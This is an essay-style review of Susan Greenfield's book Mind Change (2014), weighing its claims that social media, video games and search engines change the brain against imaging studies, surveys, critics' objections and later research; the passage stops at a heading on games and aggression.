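# Susan Greenfield's Mind Change (2014): its claims about social media, video games, search engines and the brain

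## The book and its central argument

Susan Greenfield's *Mind Change* is a popular science book about digital technology and the brain. Rider published it in London on 21 August 2014, and Random House published the American edition on 10 February 2015. Greenfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, argues that heavy use of social networks, video games and search engines may be changing how people think, feel and relate to one another, because the brain adapts to whatever it does repeatedly. She calls these effects "mind change" to echo "climate change".

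Greenfield (born 1950) has spent most of her scientific career studying the brain mechanisms of Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. She directed the Royal Institution, a London organisation known for its public science lectures, from 1998 to 2010. She has sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, as an independent since 2001. Her laboratory research relevant to the book covers dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, motivation and movement, and the effects of stimulating surroundings on the brain.

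Greenfield was worried about screens before she wrote the book. In April 2006 she spoke in the Lords about television, computers and drugs in children's education, and the magazine *The New Atlantis* reprinted the speech as *'Stumbling into a Powerful Technology'*. The debate that led to the book took place on 12 February 2009 and, according to UK Parliament's *Social media and children* (2009), concerned the growth of social networking among children and whether the safeguards for their privacy were adequate. Greenfield recalls in her preface that peers customarily speak from their own expertise. She knew nothing about regulation, so she offered an argument from neuroscience which, she says, any of her colleagues could have made. But she went further than that account suggests. Medical Xpress' *British researcher says Facebook a brain drain* (2009) quoted her prediction that the mid-century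 mind "might almost be infantilized", with short attention spans and an inability to empathise, and described the uproar that followed in the British press.

On 5 December 2011 Greenfield (2011) opened a second Lords debate by asking what the government had done to assess the impact of digital technologies on the mind. Her speech outlined most of the book, including the phrase "mind change" and the comparison with climate change. The schools minister, Lord Hill, replied that he knew of no broad body of evidence that reasonable use was harmful, and she could not reply under the rules of the debate. Random House telephoned at about that time to commission a book, which she describes as partly her answer to the minister.

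*Mind Change* has 20 short chapters. In the first four, Greenfield compares mind change to climate change. Chapters 5 to 8 explain how the brain works, how experience changes it, how it becomes an individual mind and how a person can lose that mind. Chapters 9 to 12 cover social networking (its appeal, then identity, relationships and society), chapters 13 to 15 cover video games (their appeal, then attention, aggression and recklessness), and chapters 16 and 17 cover search engines and web surfing. The last three chapters deal with changes in thinking, newer devices such as Google Glass, and what to do. Greenfield considered studies published by July 2013. She gave priority to peer-reviewed papers and to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of one question, but she says the book is not a systematic review. She also draws on surveys, press reports and anecdotes, which she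 says she uses mostly to raise questions.

Greenfield summarises her claims on page 265, in a passage reproduced by Davies (2016) in *Susan Greenfield, Mind Change*, a review for the journal *New Media & Society*. Social networking sites "could worsen communication skills and reduce interpersonal empathy", and people might come to build their identities around the approval of an audience. Obsessive gaming could make players more reckless and aggressive and shorten their attention spans. Heavy reliance on search engines could produce "agile mental processing at the expense of deep knowledge and understanding". Greenfield hedges each claim with "could" or "might", and concedes straight afterwards that so brief a list comes close to caricature. She thinks screens inflate the ordinary human wants to stand out, to belong to a group and to be gratified at once, rather than turning people into the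 unfeeling robots of older science fiction.

### The three-step argument

Underneath the separate claims lies a short general argument, which Greenfield traces to her 2009 speech:

1. The human brain adapts to its environment.
2. The environment is changing in an unprecedented way.
3. So the brain may also be changing in an unprecedented way.

Greenfield has hardly altered her argument since. In another Lords debate, *Children and Young People*, on 17 January 2019, she again began by observing that humans occupy more ecological niches than any other species because they adapt so well (Greenfield, 2019).

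Adaptation here means neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections and structure in response to experience. Greenfield gave an example when Stephen Sackur interviewed her on the BBC programme *Hard Talk* (2014). A newborn baby sees its mother's face as abstract blobs. As the baby sees the face repeatedly, connections form between brain cells around that pattern, and the baby comes to see the blobs as a face, then as a face unlike others, and finally as one with a meaning that no other face has. Even identical twins end up with different brains because their experiences differ.

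Nobody in the dispute denies that experience changes the brain. Tara Brabazon (2014), reviewing *Mind Change* for *Times Higher Education*, calls the premise reasonable, and the physiologist Nicholas Price, in *Susan Greenfield (2014), Mind Change*, one half of a double review for the journal *Reinvention*, calls it widely accepted. But the premise is hard to dispute because it is so broad. Learning a new bus route also changes the brain, so plasticity alone gives no reason to think that an hour on Facebook matters more than an hour on the bus.

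Brabazon calls Greenfield's premise that digitisation is unprecedented "conjecture and unprovable", and asks whether it is really more unprecedented than industrialisation or urbanisation were. Hasan Suida, the other reviewer in *Reinvention*, also considers the premise unprovable and asks whether the comparison is with the discovery of agriculture or the industrial revolution. Greenfield had heard a version of this objection in the 2011 debate, when Lucas reminded his fellow peers that Socrates had warned against writing and that television had been the scare of his own youth (*Digital Technology Debate*, 2011).

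Greenfield devotes a chapter to how today's screens differ from earlier technologies. She grants that cars, printing and electric light transformed life. Television, she argues, fitted into the life that families already led. Broadcasts filled a few evening hours, a household had one set at most, and people watched together, much as Victorians had gathered round the piano. In her view, today's screens take up more of a person's active attention, and they have changed from a means to an end. A car takes its driver somewhere and a refrigerator keeps food fresh, but the screen has become a place to live, where a person can shop, work, play, learn and make friends.

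The measurable part of this answer is weaker than it looks. Greenfield cites American young people who spend more than 53 hours a week on entertainment media, or nearly eleven hours a day if simultaneous uses are counted separately. That total includes television and music, the older media she contrasts with the new. According to her notes, British 12- to 15-year-olds in 2012 spent 17 hours a week on the internet and another 17 watching television. The point about means and ends is more interesting, but it describes a possibility open to users without showing how many have taken it up.

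Price also points out that the effects of technology are hard to separate from those of social and cultural changes happening at the same time. Greenfield herself gives examples of such changes. She mentions divorce, remarriage and more demanding work patterns when she describes the decline of the family meal, and she notes that a risk-averse culture keeps children indoors. If children are growing up differently, screens are one of several possible causes.

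Perhaps too much weight is put on whether the change is unprecedented, since that doesn't settle whether it harms children or even affects them much. A new kind of environment also need not change the brain in a new way, because people may adapt to it through ordinary learning. The conclusion that the brain "may" be changing is therefore easy to accept but tells us very little. It doesn't specify how large the change is, which abilities it affects and in which direction, or whether anyone is worse off for it. Greenfield often recognises this. In the 2011 speech she said that the brain would adapt "for good or ill", and she listed likely gains, including better visuo-motor coordination and the kind of mental agility that IQ tests reward. At other times she drops the "may". On *Hard Talk*, Sackur read out a passage she had written in the *Daily Mail*, which said that "digital immersive technology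 is rewiring our brains", and she stood by it.

The experts Greenfield cites disagree about how much people have changed, and she gives no measurements to support either side. Michael Merzenich, a pioneer of research on plasticity, saw "little question" that the average modern brain works in a substantially different way from those of earlier generations. Neil Selwyn, then at the Institute of Education in London, argued that young people today are not fundamentally different from their predecessors, and that many of them use technology in passive and unremarkable ways.

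Greenfield answers the demand for proof by calling mind change a paradigm in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, a broad way of seeing a field that no single experiment could confirm or refute. She adds that nobody can prove that screens have no effect at all. Both points are correct, but they count against using the general thesis as a warning, because a claim that no result could contradict gives a parent nothing to act on. Her example of scientific stubbornness is the case of stomach ulcers, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren overturned the accepted view there with a specific claim, that a particular bacterium causes them. In her telling, Marshall tested it by drinking a culture of the bacterium, falling ill and curing himself with antibiotics. The parts of *Mind Change* that researchers can test are its specific claims about empathy, attention, aggression and understanding.

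### Correlation and cause

Much of the evidence for those particular claims is correlational, meaning that people who use a technology more also tend to score higher or lower on some trait. Greenfield says in both the book and the 2011 speech that a correlation does not prove a cause. She treats a correlation as a reason to look for a cause, as epidemiologists did with smoking and cancer.

Greenfield gives an example in which cause and effect are hard to tell apart. If children who spend more time on screens take less exercise, the screens may be keeping them indoors, or children who already dislike sport may be turning to screens. She compares these two explanations to the chicken and the egg and says that she cannot settle the matter. She does not mention at this point that something else may cause both. For example, a child who lives on a busy road with no park nearby may have little to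 do outdoors and plenty of time for games.

Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart with a cross-sectional study, which compares people at one moment. A longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly, can show whether the screen time or the inactivity came first, though the busy road may still have caused both. An experiment is more informative because randomly assigning children to more or less screen time should make the two groups alike in other respects, so a later difference in exercise would be evidence that screen time caused it.

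Even if screens do cause harm, it may come entirely from lost exercise, because time at a screen replaces time spent running about. Researchers call this displacement, and it would happen whether or not screens had any special effect on the brain. Greenfield often makes the point about lost hours, but it is separate from her argument about adaptation and has a different remedy, since a child could keep the games and make up the exercise.

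The same caution applies to favourable findings. Lord Black of Brentwood, speaking after Greenfield in the 2011 debate, cited a survey of 3,000 pupils in which 57 per cent of young bloggers enjoyed writing, compared with 40 per cent of those who did not blog. Blogging may have taught them to enjoy writing, but it seems at least as likely that children who already enjoyed writing started blogs.

### The comparison with climate change

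Greenfield explains in her preface how she came to compare mind change with climate change. Some 35 years earlier, when she was working in Paris, a colleague showed her a newspaper photograph of a bearded man from the green movement and laughed at him as a crank. Climate change meant nothing to her then. Decades later it shaped public policy, and she suspects that mind change is now where climate change was in her Paris days. She describes both as global, unprecedented, controversial and multifaceted. By "multifaceted" she means that mind change raises separate questions about friendship, attention, aggression and learning, as climate change does about energy, water and carbon, so it makes no sense to ask whether computers are simply good or bad.

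These parallels are real but loose. One could say the same four things about cheap air travel. They also leave out the reason most people take climate change seriously: scientists have a physical mechanism and a common measure, temperature, with which to test it. Suida makes the same objection, contrasting climate change, a theory that has undergone years of scrutiny, with "mind change", a phrase that Greenfield coined.

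Sackur raised a different objection on *Hard Talk*. Many people believe that climate change is irreversible once it has happened, he said, but a brain as plastic as Greenfield describes should be able to change back. She agreed at once. Analogies "only go so far", she said, and the brain's adaptability is good news because it "gives us a chance". People can only limit the damage to the climate, she argued, but they could use digital technology to build a better environment than they have now. Her reply is fair, but it makes her warning somewhat less urgent. If a brain can readapt, a bad effect need last no longer than the habit behind it, unless the habit comes at an age when a missed skill is hard to make up later. Her fears for children who get too little practice at reading faces depend on that claim about timing, which plasticity alone does not establish.

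Davies thinks the climate is the wrong comparison, because media affect people more individually than greenhouse gases do. He prefers to compare media to processed food, where the dose and the product matter, some people are more susceptible than others, and a sensible person changes their diet without giving up eating. He says tobacco might be a closer comparison in some cases, since one student's laptop can distract the students sitting nearby, much as smoke reaches people at the next table. Greenfield has wavered on the tobacco comparison. She invoked the early research on smoking and cancer in 2011, but told Sackur three years later that she did not want to give the impression that screens were a similar case.

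There is one more difference from climate change that Greenfield insists on, and it leads to her recommendations. Most people would rather the planet did not get hotter, but they have no such agreement about what sort of minds they want. On pages 269 and 270 she therefore proposes four things, which she says can go on side by side:

- People should discuss and decide what kind of society they want and which traits they value in individuals. She suggests that newspapers and broadcasters begin the debate, and wonders whether someone might make a film to do for mind change what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for the climate.
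- Researchers should survey parents, teachers, psychiatrists, neuroscientists and young users around the world about their views.
- Governments and private funders should pay for more research, from the molecular level to the social.
- Developers should invent software to offset whatever deficiencies too much screen time may cause.

Greenfield's most concrete ideas are for software. In a note she imagines a game in which characters who are shot stay dead, and play stops while a real person describes what it is like to be shot or to lose a relative. She also imagines a diary that looks like a Facebook page but that only its owner can ever see.

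Price complains that after 20 chapters readers get no practical rules for their own behaviour and no clear idea of what the future research would involve. He is right about the rules, but Greenfield had been more specific about research in the House of Lords in 2011. She asked for epidemiological studies of screen-based lifestyles and for protected funding to investigate the neural mechanisms of addiction and attention, and the long-term effects of different screen activities on the brain's structure and function.

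## Brain studies: plasticity, scans and dopamine

### What practice does to the brain

Greenfield opens her chapter on plasticity with London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets for an oral examination called the Knowledge. The blog post *Change your brain* (2014) describes a 2000 study in which Eleanor Maguire and colleagues at University College London scanned 16 male drivers and 50 other healthy men. In the drivers, the back of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, was larger and part of the front was smaller. The back tended to be largest in those who had driven longest.

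Greenfield argues that the link with years on the job rules out the possibility that a large hippocampus led these men to become drivers. The link doesn't quite rule this out, because men who found navigation easy may also have stayed in the trade longer. Maguire and Katherine Woollett addressed this problem in a 2011 follow-up. Scientific American reported that they tracked 79 trainees for four years, along with 31 people of similar age, education and intelligence who did not drive taxis. Everyone began with hippocampi of about the same size. By the end, according to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning*, the trainees who qualified had gained grey matter (tissue made up largely of nerve cell bodies) at the back of the hippocampus. The trainees who failed and the comparison group showed no change.

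This is much better evidence than the original study, but Greenfield's chapter leaves it out. It is still limited because nobody assigned the trainees to pass or fail, so those who passed may have studied harder or had brains that changed more readily. Those who passed were also worse than the other groups at recalling a complicated drawing after half an hour.

The effect is narrow. The Dish's *The Brains Of London Cabbies* (2011) quotes the science writer Ed Yong, who notes that doctors, memory champions and London bus drivers do not have the cabbies' enlarged hippocampus. Bus drivers spend as long on the road, but they follow fixed routes. The kind of mental work people do therefore seems to matter, and "screen use" covers many kinds.

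Greenfield also describes experiments on people learning a new skill. In one, volunteers practised juggling three balls every day for three months. Scans before and after the training showed an increase in grey matter. After three more months without juggling, the volunteers had lost the skill and most of the added grey matter. A related experiment found changes within seven days, and they were fastest at the start, when the jugglers were still unskilled. Greenfield infers that learning something new changes the brain more than continuing to practise it. If she is right, a game may change a player's brain less once it is familiar, which is hard to reconcile with her emphasis on total hours of play.

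Greenfield slightly misdescribes the experiment behind her most striking example. For five days, one group practised a five-finger piano exercise while another only imagined practising it. Greenfield reports that brain scans showed almost the same changes in both groups. Alvaro Pascual-Leone's team did find this, but they mapped the brain with magnetic pulses that made the hand muscles twitch rather than scanning it.

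All these people were concentrating on a task, and Greenfield says that plasticity in humans seems to require voluntary movement or conscious attention. To extend her argument from training to everyday life, she cites studies of animals in "enriched" cages, which have more space and objects such as wheels and ladders. Rats in such cages grow a thicker cortex, the brain's outer layer, and more connections between cells. In one experiment on mice, a week of enrichment had no effect, but the effects of four weeks lasted two months and those of eight weeks lasted six months. These studies compare enriched cages with bare laboratory ones, and Greenfield acknowledges a dispute over whether enrichment adds something special or merely makes up for poor housing. The effects she lists are also all beneficial, so someone could use the same evidence to argue in favor of video games.

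### Scans of gamers and heavy internet users

Greenfield applies the taxi-driver principle to gamers. Her main evidence is *The neural basis of video gaming* (2011), a study by Simone Kühn, then at Ghent University, and colleagues. They scanned 154 healthy 14-year-olds in Berlin and compared the volume of grey matter, point by point, in those who played often and those who did not. Frequent players had more grey matter in the left ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward and motivation. Players with more grey matter there also decided faster in a gambling task. In a second task, frequent players showed more activity in the same region when they learned they had lost money.

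The frequent players, who played at least nine hours a week, were 52 boys and 24 girls, and the infrequent players were 20 boys and 58 girls (Brown, 2011). Boys made up 68 per cent of one group and 26 per cent of the other, so the researchers had to rely on statistical adjustment to separate the effects of gaming from those of sex.

The larger problem is that the enlargement may have come before the gaming. Greenfield says it was clearer in teenagers who had played for longer, and she takes this as a sign that playing caused it. But children who find games unusually rewarding will play more of them, so a pre-existing difference would produce the same pattern. Live Science's *Brains of Excessive Gamers Similar to Addicts* quotes the researchers' own suggestion that people with a larger ventral striatum "might experience video gaming as more rewarding in the first place". In comments the Science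 Media Centre circulated to journalists, an expert called which came first the "burning question" and said that only scans repeated over time could answer it.

Greenfield does discuss the possibility that the brain difference came before the gaming. She cites Kirk Erickson's finding that people with a larger dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, went on to learn a video game better. She then suggests a compromise in which the upper part predisposes people to play and playing changes the lower part, though she admits that neuroscience is seldom so tidy. Kühn's comparison gives no reason to prefer this explanation to predisposition in both parts, because Kühn had no scans from before the gaming, whereas Maguire and Woollett had scans from before the training.

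Kai Yuan and colleagues studied much heavier use in *Microstructure abnormalities in adolescents with internet addiction disorder* (2011). They compared 18 young people in China whose internet use met criteria for addiction with 18 others of similar age. The first group had less grey matter in several regions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (involved in planning and self-control) and the cerebellum (which helps to coordinate movement). Their white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, also differed. In some places, those who had been addicted longest had the least grey matter. This suggests that heavy internet use might reduce grey matter, but a single round of scans on 36 people cannot show that it did. The brain differences may have come first, with the people who had the most pronounced ones developing the problem earlier.

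After the book appeared, Greenfield also cited a study of media multitasking by Kep Kee Loh and Ryota Kanai (2014). Loh and Kanai asked 75 adults how often they used several media at once, and found that heavier multitaskers had less dense grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling attention and emotion. They stated that their design could not establish whether the multitasking or the lower density came first.

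The scan results are inconsistent. Kühn found more grey matter in part of the striatum, but the systematic review *Neural Basis of Video Gaming* (2017) lists a study of 14 young adults in which those with gaming disorder had a smaller striatum. Yuan found less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex, whereas *Positive Association of Video Game Playing with Left Frontal Cortical Thickness* (2014) linked gaming to a thicker frontal cortex in adolescents. *An Update Overview on Brain Imaging Studies of Internet Gaming Disorder* reports that some studies found lower white matter density in players with gaming disorder and others found higher density, though in different regions.

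Perhaps the most instructive comparison in the systematic review involves 55 young men. Some had gaming disorder and played about 9 hours a day, others were professional players who trained for slightly longer, and the rest played about an hour a day. The professionals had more grey matter than the disordered players in the left cingulate cortex and less in the left thalamus. Hours alone cannot explain the difference, because the two groups played for almost the same time. It may have come from how they played or from differences that existed before they started gaming.

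### Dopamine and the comparison with Ecstasy

Greenfield's claim about dopamine depends on a different kind of scan, positron emission tomography (PET), which measures dopamine indirectly. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to some of the same receptors as dopamine. When nerve cells release more dopamine, it occupies some of those receptors, so less tracer can attach and the scanner picks up a weaker signal. A drop in the signal during a task is therefore evidence that dopamine has risen.

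In 1998 Matthias Koepp and colleagues at Hammersmith Hospital in London used this method on eight men. They scanned each man while he steered a tank around a battlefield on a screen, earning money as he progressed, and while he looked at a blank screen. Tracer binding fell during the game, most of all in the ventral striatum, and it fell further in the men who played better. The experiment was the first to show dopamine release in people during an ordinary activity. But the sample was small, the prospect of money may have contributed to the effect, and a single session can't show what happens after years of play.

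The comparison with Ecstasy comes from another experiment, which Aviv Weinstein of the Hadassah medical centre in Jerusalem described in 2010. Healthy volunteers had fewer available dopamine receptors in the striatum after playing a motorcycle game, but former chronic users of Ecstasy showed no change. Greenfield reasons that the game released dopamine in the healthy volunteers, while the former users were so used to large amounts of it that the game added nothing. She concludes that taking Ecstasy and playing a game appear to be similar experiences for the brain.

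The conclusion does not follow, because the experiment never compared the effects of taking Ecstasy with those of playing a game. The missing response in former users may mean that heavy drug use had blunted their dopamine system, in which case a good meal might also have produced no response. Or they may have differed from the other volunteers before they took the drug. Ecstasy acts mainly by releasing serotonin, a different chemical messenger, so dopamine is a poor basis for equating it with anything. People also release dopamine when they eat or listen to music they love, so dopamine release alone does not make an activity similar to taking a drug.

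Davies repeats the comparison in an otherwise careful review, listing dopamine release "comparable to using Ecstasy" among the peer-reviewed findings in the book, although it is Greenfield's interpretation of a finding. Greenfield is more cautious elsewhere in the same chapter, where she writes that there is nothing magical inside the dopamine molecule and that its effect depends on where in the brain it acts and in what circumstances. She also thinks that addicted gamers differ from other players in degree rather than kind.

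### From brain change to behaviour

The main objections to this evidence predate the book. In *Debating Greenfield*, published on 12 August 2011, the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2011) responded to her use of a study of Chinese students with internet addiction, apparently Yuan's. He pointed out that the students might have become addicted because their brains already differed. He added that even if heavy internet use had reduced their grey matter, nobody knows what a slight reduction in those regions does to thought or behaviour. "It might not do anything," he wrote. Every change in behaviour involves some change in the brain, but not every change in the brain alters behaviour, so he thought researchers should study the behaviour.

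Greenfield's own examples support him. She treats a larger hippocampus in taxi drivers as an achievement, but a larger striatum in gamers and less grey matter in internet addicts as worries. She may be right each time, but she cannot know this from the volume of tissue. Teenagers, for instance, normally lose grey matter in the cortex as they mature. Scans also do not show what has happened to the cells. Wellcome's *Changes in London taxi drivers' brains driven by acquiring 'the Knowledge'*, which announced the follow-up study, offered two explanations for the growth: new nerve cells, or stronger connections between existing ones.

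Scans are more useful when researchers also measure behaviour. The taxi trainees, for example, had demonstrably learned London's streets. Kühn's gamers decided faster in the gambling task, which fits Greenfield's suggestion that gaming makes people more reckless. But quick decisions are not necessarily risky, and practised players may simply be good at deciding fast.

Greenfield answered her critics in *The Impact of Screen Technologies* (2015), a letter to the medical journal *BMJ*. She wrote that "the chicken-and-egg problem applies to many such findings", that the book discusses it throughout, and that researchers need large longitudinal studies of every aspect of screen use. This fairly describes the gaming chapter, which returns to the problem several times. She does not answer Neuroskeptic's other point, because a longitudinal study that only measured brain volume would not show whether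 anyone thought or behaved differently.

### The dispute over "typical use"

Her letter replied to *The debate over digital technology and young people* (2015), an editorial by Bell, Bishop and Przybylski. They wrote that there was "currently no evidence from neuroscience studies that typical internet use harms the adolescent brain", and cited a 2014 article by Kathryn Mills, who had found that experimental evidence was scarce. That is a good reason not to announce harm, but it does not show that ordinary use is safe.

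Greenfield objected that they never defined "typical". She again pointed to a total of nearly eleven hours a day among teenagers, and asked where harmless use ends and misuse begins. Her complaint is justified, because reassurance about typical use means little if typical use is now very heavy. But her own term, "excessive", has the same problem.

Kühn's cut-off of nine hours a week is about 77 minutes a day, and the teenagers she studied played for an average of 12 hours a week, so her results concern ordinary gaming. They show a difference in the brain but not harm. The addiction studies concern people who already had problems, often after playing for most of their waking hours. The editorial was right on this narrow point about the evidence available in 2015, though Davies adds that researchers had studied media and the brain for less time than media and behaviour.

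### Later imaging studies

Researchers still publish studies that compare groups using a single round of scans, and some draw conclusions as bold as Greenfield's but in the opposite direction. *Action Video Gaming Enhances Brain Structure* (Mukherjee, Cahill and Dhamala, 2025) compared 27 players of fast action games with non-players. The players had a thicker cortex in occipital and parietal regions, which handle vision and spatial attention. A single round of scans cannot establish that gaming caused this difference, as the word "enhances" in the title implies.

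Experiments that assign people to play video games can show whether playing changes the brain. In *Playing Super Mario induces structural brain plasticity* (2014), Kühn's team had 23 adults play Super Mario 64 for half an hour a day for two months, and compared them with 25 who did not. The players gained grey matter in the right hippocampus, the right prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum. *Impact of video games on plasticity of the hippocampus* (2018), by Greg West and colleagues, reported more mixed results. They randomly assigned adults to play about 90 hours of either action shooting games or 3D platform games like Super Mario. Among those who played shooters, people who navigated by building a mental map gained grey matter in the hippocampus, while people who relied on memorised turns lost it. Those who played platform games gained grey matter in the hippocampus or a neighbouring region.

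These experiments support Greenfield's basic claim that games can change the brain's structure, at least over a few months in small groups of adults. They are also evidence against any general judgment of gaming, because the direction of the change depended on the game and how the person played it.

For children, the best evidence comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which enrolled nearly 12,000 American nine- and ten-year-olds. In *Long-term impact of digital media on brain development in children* (2024), Samson Nivins and colleagues used its data to follow children for four years, with a scan every two years, and took account of family circumstances and genetic predisposition. Children who played more video games ended up with a very slightly larger cerebellum (β = 0.01). Gaming had no detectable effect on the growth of the striatum or the surface area of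 the cortex, and television had no detectable effect on any of the three measures. Heavy users of social media ended up with a slightly smaller cerebellum than light users (β = −0.03), a difference the researchers considered negligible.

Nivins and colleagues ran a far stronger test than Kühn's of whether gaming enlarges the striatum, and they found no sign that it does. This does not quite settle the question, because they measured the whole striatum and could have missed growth confined to the lower left part. An average effect close to zero could also hide larger effects in the few children who play for most of the day, the group Greenfield says she is most worried about.

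## Surveys and experiments on social networking, games and search

### Social networking and empathy

Greenfield argues that people get good at what they rehearse, and that someone who types a hurtful remark gets no practice at reading the reaction on the other person's face. Her main evidence that empathy has fallen is a single study, which she describes as a survey of 14,000 Michigan college students in an extract from the book printed with the 2014 newspaper interview *Susan Greenfield*. She says the study cannot show a cause, but calls the correlation between the fall in empathy and the rise of social networking sites "somewhat eerie".

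She describes the study wrongly. The researchers were at Michigan, but the students came from all over the United States, and the data came from more than one survey. *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011), by Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing, pooled 72 samples of students, 13,737 people in all, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Scores for concern about others fell most, followed by scores for seeing things from another person's point of view. In the University of Michigan's *Empathy*, Konrath said recent students were about 40 per cent lower in empathy than those of 20 or 30 years earlier. The mistake about Michigan does little harm to Greenfield's case, since a national sample is better evidence than one from a single state. The figure of 14,000 is more misleading, because the trend was calculated from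 72 averages rather than 14,000 individual answers, as Language Log's *Psycho kids today* points out.

Live Science's *Today's College Students Lack Empathy* reported that Konrath and O'Brien, like Greenfield, suspected technology, suggesting growing exposure to media, including video games, as one reason for the decline in empathy.

But the trend then reversed. Konrath and colleagues updated their analysis in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, and found that both kinds of empathy had risen since 2009. Two large national surveys showed the same thing. According to Scientific American's *The kids are all right* (2026), empathy was lowest in 2007, and a decade later it was higher than at any other time in the 39 years. Facebook had about 50 million users in 2007 and more than two billion in 2018, so empathy recovered as social networking became nearly universal. This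 doesn't show that Facebook makes students kinder, and the questionnaire measures only how empathetic people think they are, but the correlation that made Greenfield suspicious no longer holds.

Greenfield told her interviewer that narcissism was rising while self-esteem fell. Scientific American reports a 2021 study by Konrath, Jean Twenge and others in which narcissism among American students rose from 1982 to 2009 and then declined until at least 2016.

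Greenfield also cites a study of brain waves in young people who used the internet excessively. Their brains responded less strongly than other people's to pictures of faces, and she infers that faces mattered no more to them than everyday objects. By her own account, though, their brains also responded less strongly to pictures of tables, so the result is not evidence that faces in particular had become less important to them.

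Greenfield's best evidence on communication is an experiment by Leslie Seltzer and colleagues (2012), who put girls through a stressful test and compared different ways of contacting their mothers afterwards. According to Davies's summary, girls who phoned had levels of oxytocin (a hormone involved in bonding) and cortisol (a stress hormone) similar to those of girls who met their mothers in person. Girls who exchanged text messages had levels similar to those of girls who had no contact. A parent's voice apparently comforts a child in a way that text does not, which is a good reason to ring an upset child instead of texting. But a phone is also technology, and hormone levels after one conversation cannot show how years of texting affect empathy.

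### Friends, confidants and well-being

Greenfield links the fall in empathy to a loss of close friends. She relies on *Social isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006), which compared answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, in 1985 and 2004. Interviewers asked respondents to name the people they discussed important matters with. According to Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation in America*, the average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share who named nobody almost tripled to 25 per cent.

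Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the result was "almost surely" an artifact of how the 2004 survey had measured networks. The share of people with postgraduate degrees who had no confidant had supposedly risen from 1 to 16 per cent, while other surveys showed no comparable change in Americans' social lives. McPherson's team had already corrected a coding error, which lowered the 2004 figure for isolation to 23 per cent. They replied in *Models and marginals* (2009) that any plausible analysis of the data still showed a downward trend in network size. Later work on the survey strengthened Fischer's case by finding that some interviewers in 2004 had recorded improbably many people with no confidants.

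A separate survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *What is associated with the size of discussion networks?*, partly supports each side. It found that 12 per cent of Americans named no confidants, not far above the 8 per cent who did so in 1985, but that the average number of confidants was only 1.93. People may well name fewer confidants than they used to, but the reported tripling of isolation looks like a mistake.

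Even a real decline in American friendships between 1985 and 2004 would be poor evidence against social networking, because almost all of it would have happened before Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004. McPherson's team did not test whether technology was responsible, and they suggested that some people may have left out confidants they talked to online.

In their *BMJ* editorial, Bell and colleagues wrote instead that social networking generally enhances teenagers' existing friendships. Those who use it to deal with social difficulties tend to do better, while those who use it to avoid them tend to do worse. Greenfield replied in *The Impact of Screen Technologies* that people who spend more time on social media don't have larger offline networks or feel closer to their friends. This is a fair reason to doubt that social networking enhances friendships, but it doesn't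 show that social networking harms them.

They also disagreed about identity. The editorial cited evidence that people mostly portray themselves accurately on Facebook. Greenfield answered with a survey of 2,300 children aged 11 to 18, half of whom admitted lying online about their personal details. Some of those lies may have been sensible, and a child who gives a false age to open an account, or a false address to a stranger, need not have a weaker sense of self.

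The editorial's most quoted number is that internet use accounts for less than 1 per cent of people's ratings of their own well-being. It comes from a 2010 meta-analysis of correlations, so it is weak evidence about causes. Later experiments have also found small but nonzero average effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid thousands of American adults to leave one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 of a standard deviation among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only a week. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The study covered only adults in an unusually bitter political season, and participants necessarily knew whether they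 had given up the platform.

An average effect can also hide a nonlinear relationship. *Written evidence*, which Przybylski, Weinstein and Orben submitted to Parliament in 2018, cited data on more than 120,000 British adolescents in which moderate screen use had no simple association with lower well-being. Scientific American describes a study published in January 2026 that followed more than 100,000 adolescents for three years and reported a "complex and nonlinear" relationship. As with the brain scans, a small average effect does not rule out harm to heavy users, but it does mean Greenfield cannot extend the worry to everyone with a social media account. Well-being is also only a partial test of her claims, since a contented person may still be bad at listening.

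### Games and attention

Greenfield's claim that obsessive gaming could shorten attention spans draws partly on teachers, who told researchers that their pupils' attention had declined and blamed digital technology. Teachers see many children, but they may misremember what earlier pupils were like. John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler found in 2019 that well-read adults were especially likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading, apparently because they projected their present selves onto the past. Protzko also analysed 30 studies of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Scientific American reports that children could wait about three minutes in the early studies and more than eight in 2018. Patience is not the same as attention, but one would not expect this increase if games had made children more impulsive.

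The main study in Greenfield's reply to the *BMJ* is by Douglas Gentile and colleagues (2012), who followed some 3,000 children and teenagers in Singapore for three years. Those who played more video games later had more attention problems, even after the researchers allowed for earlier attention problems. Children who began with more attention problems also went on to play more. Greenfield reports both findings correctly. If both effects are real, a restless child could get caught in a loop in which gaming makes concentration harder and poor concentration makes games more attractive than homework. But the phrase "bidirectional causality" in the study's subtitle is too strong. Parents who set few limits, for example, might have children who both play more and concentrate less as they get older.

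Bell and colleagues pointed instead to experiments in which people trained on fast action games did slightly better on tests of mental performance, even when reviewers counted only the most rigorous studies. Both sets of results can be true, because a child could get better at quickly spotting a target on a crowded screen while getting worse at sitting through a long explanation of fractions.

In *Digital Media, Genetics and Risk for ADHD Symptoms in Children* (2025), Samson Nivins and colleagues, who also ran the four-year study of children's brains, followed 8,324 American children from about the age of nine. Those who used social media more gradually became slightly more inattentive on average. Gaming and television showed no such link, and children who were already inattentive did not go on to use social media more. Greenfield may therefore have been right to worry about attention but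 wrong to focus on video games.

### Games and aggression

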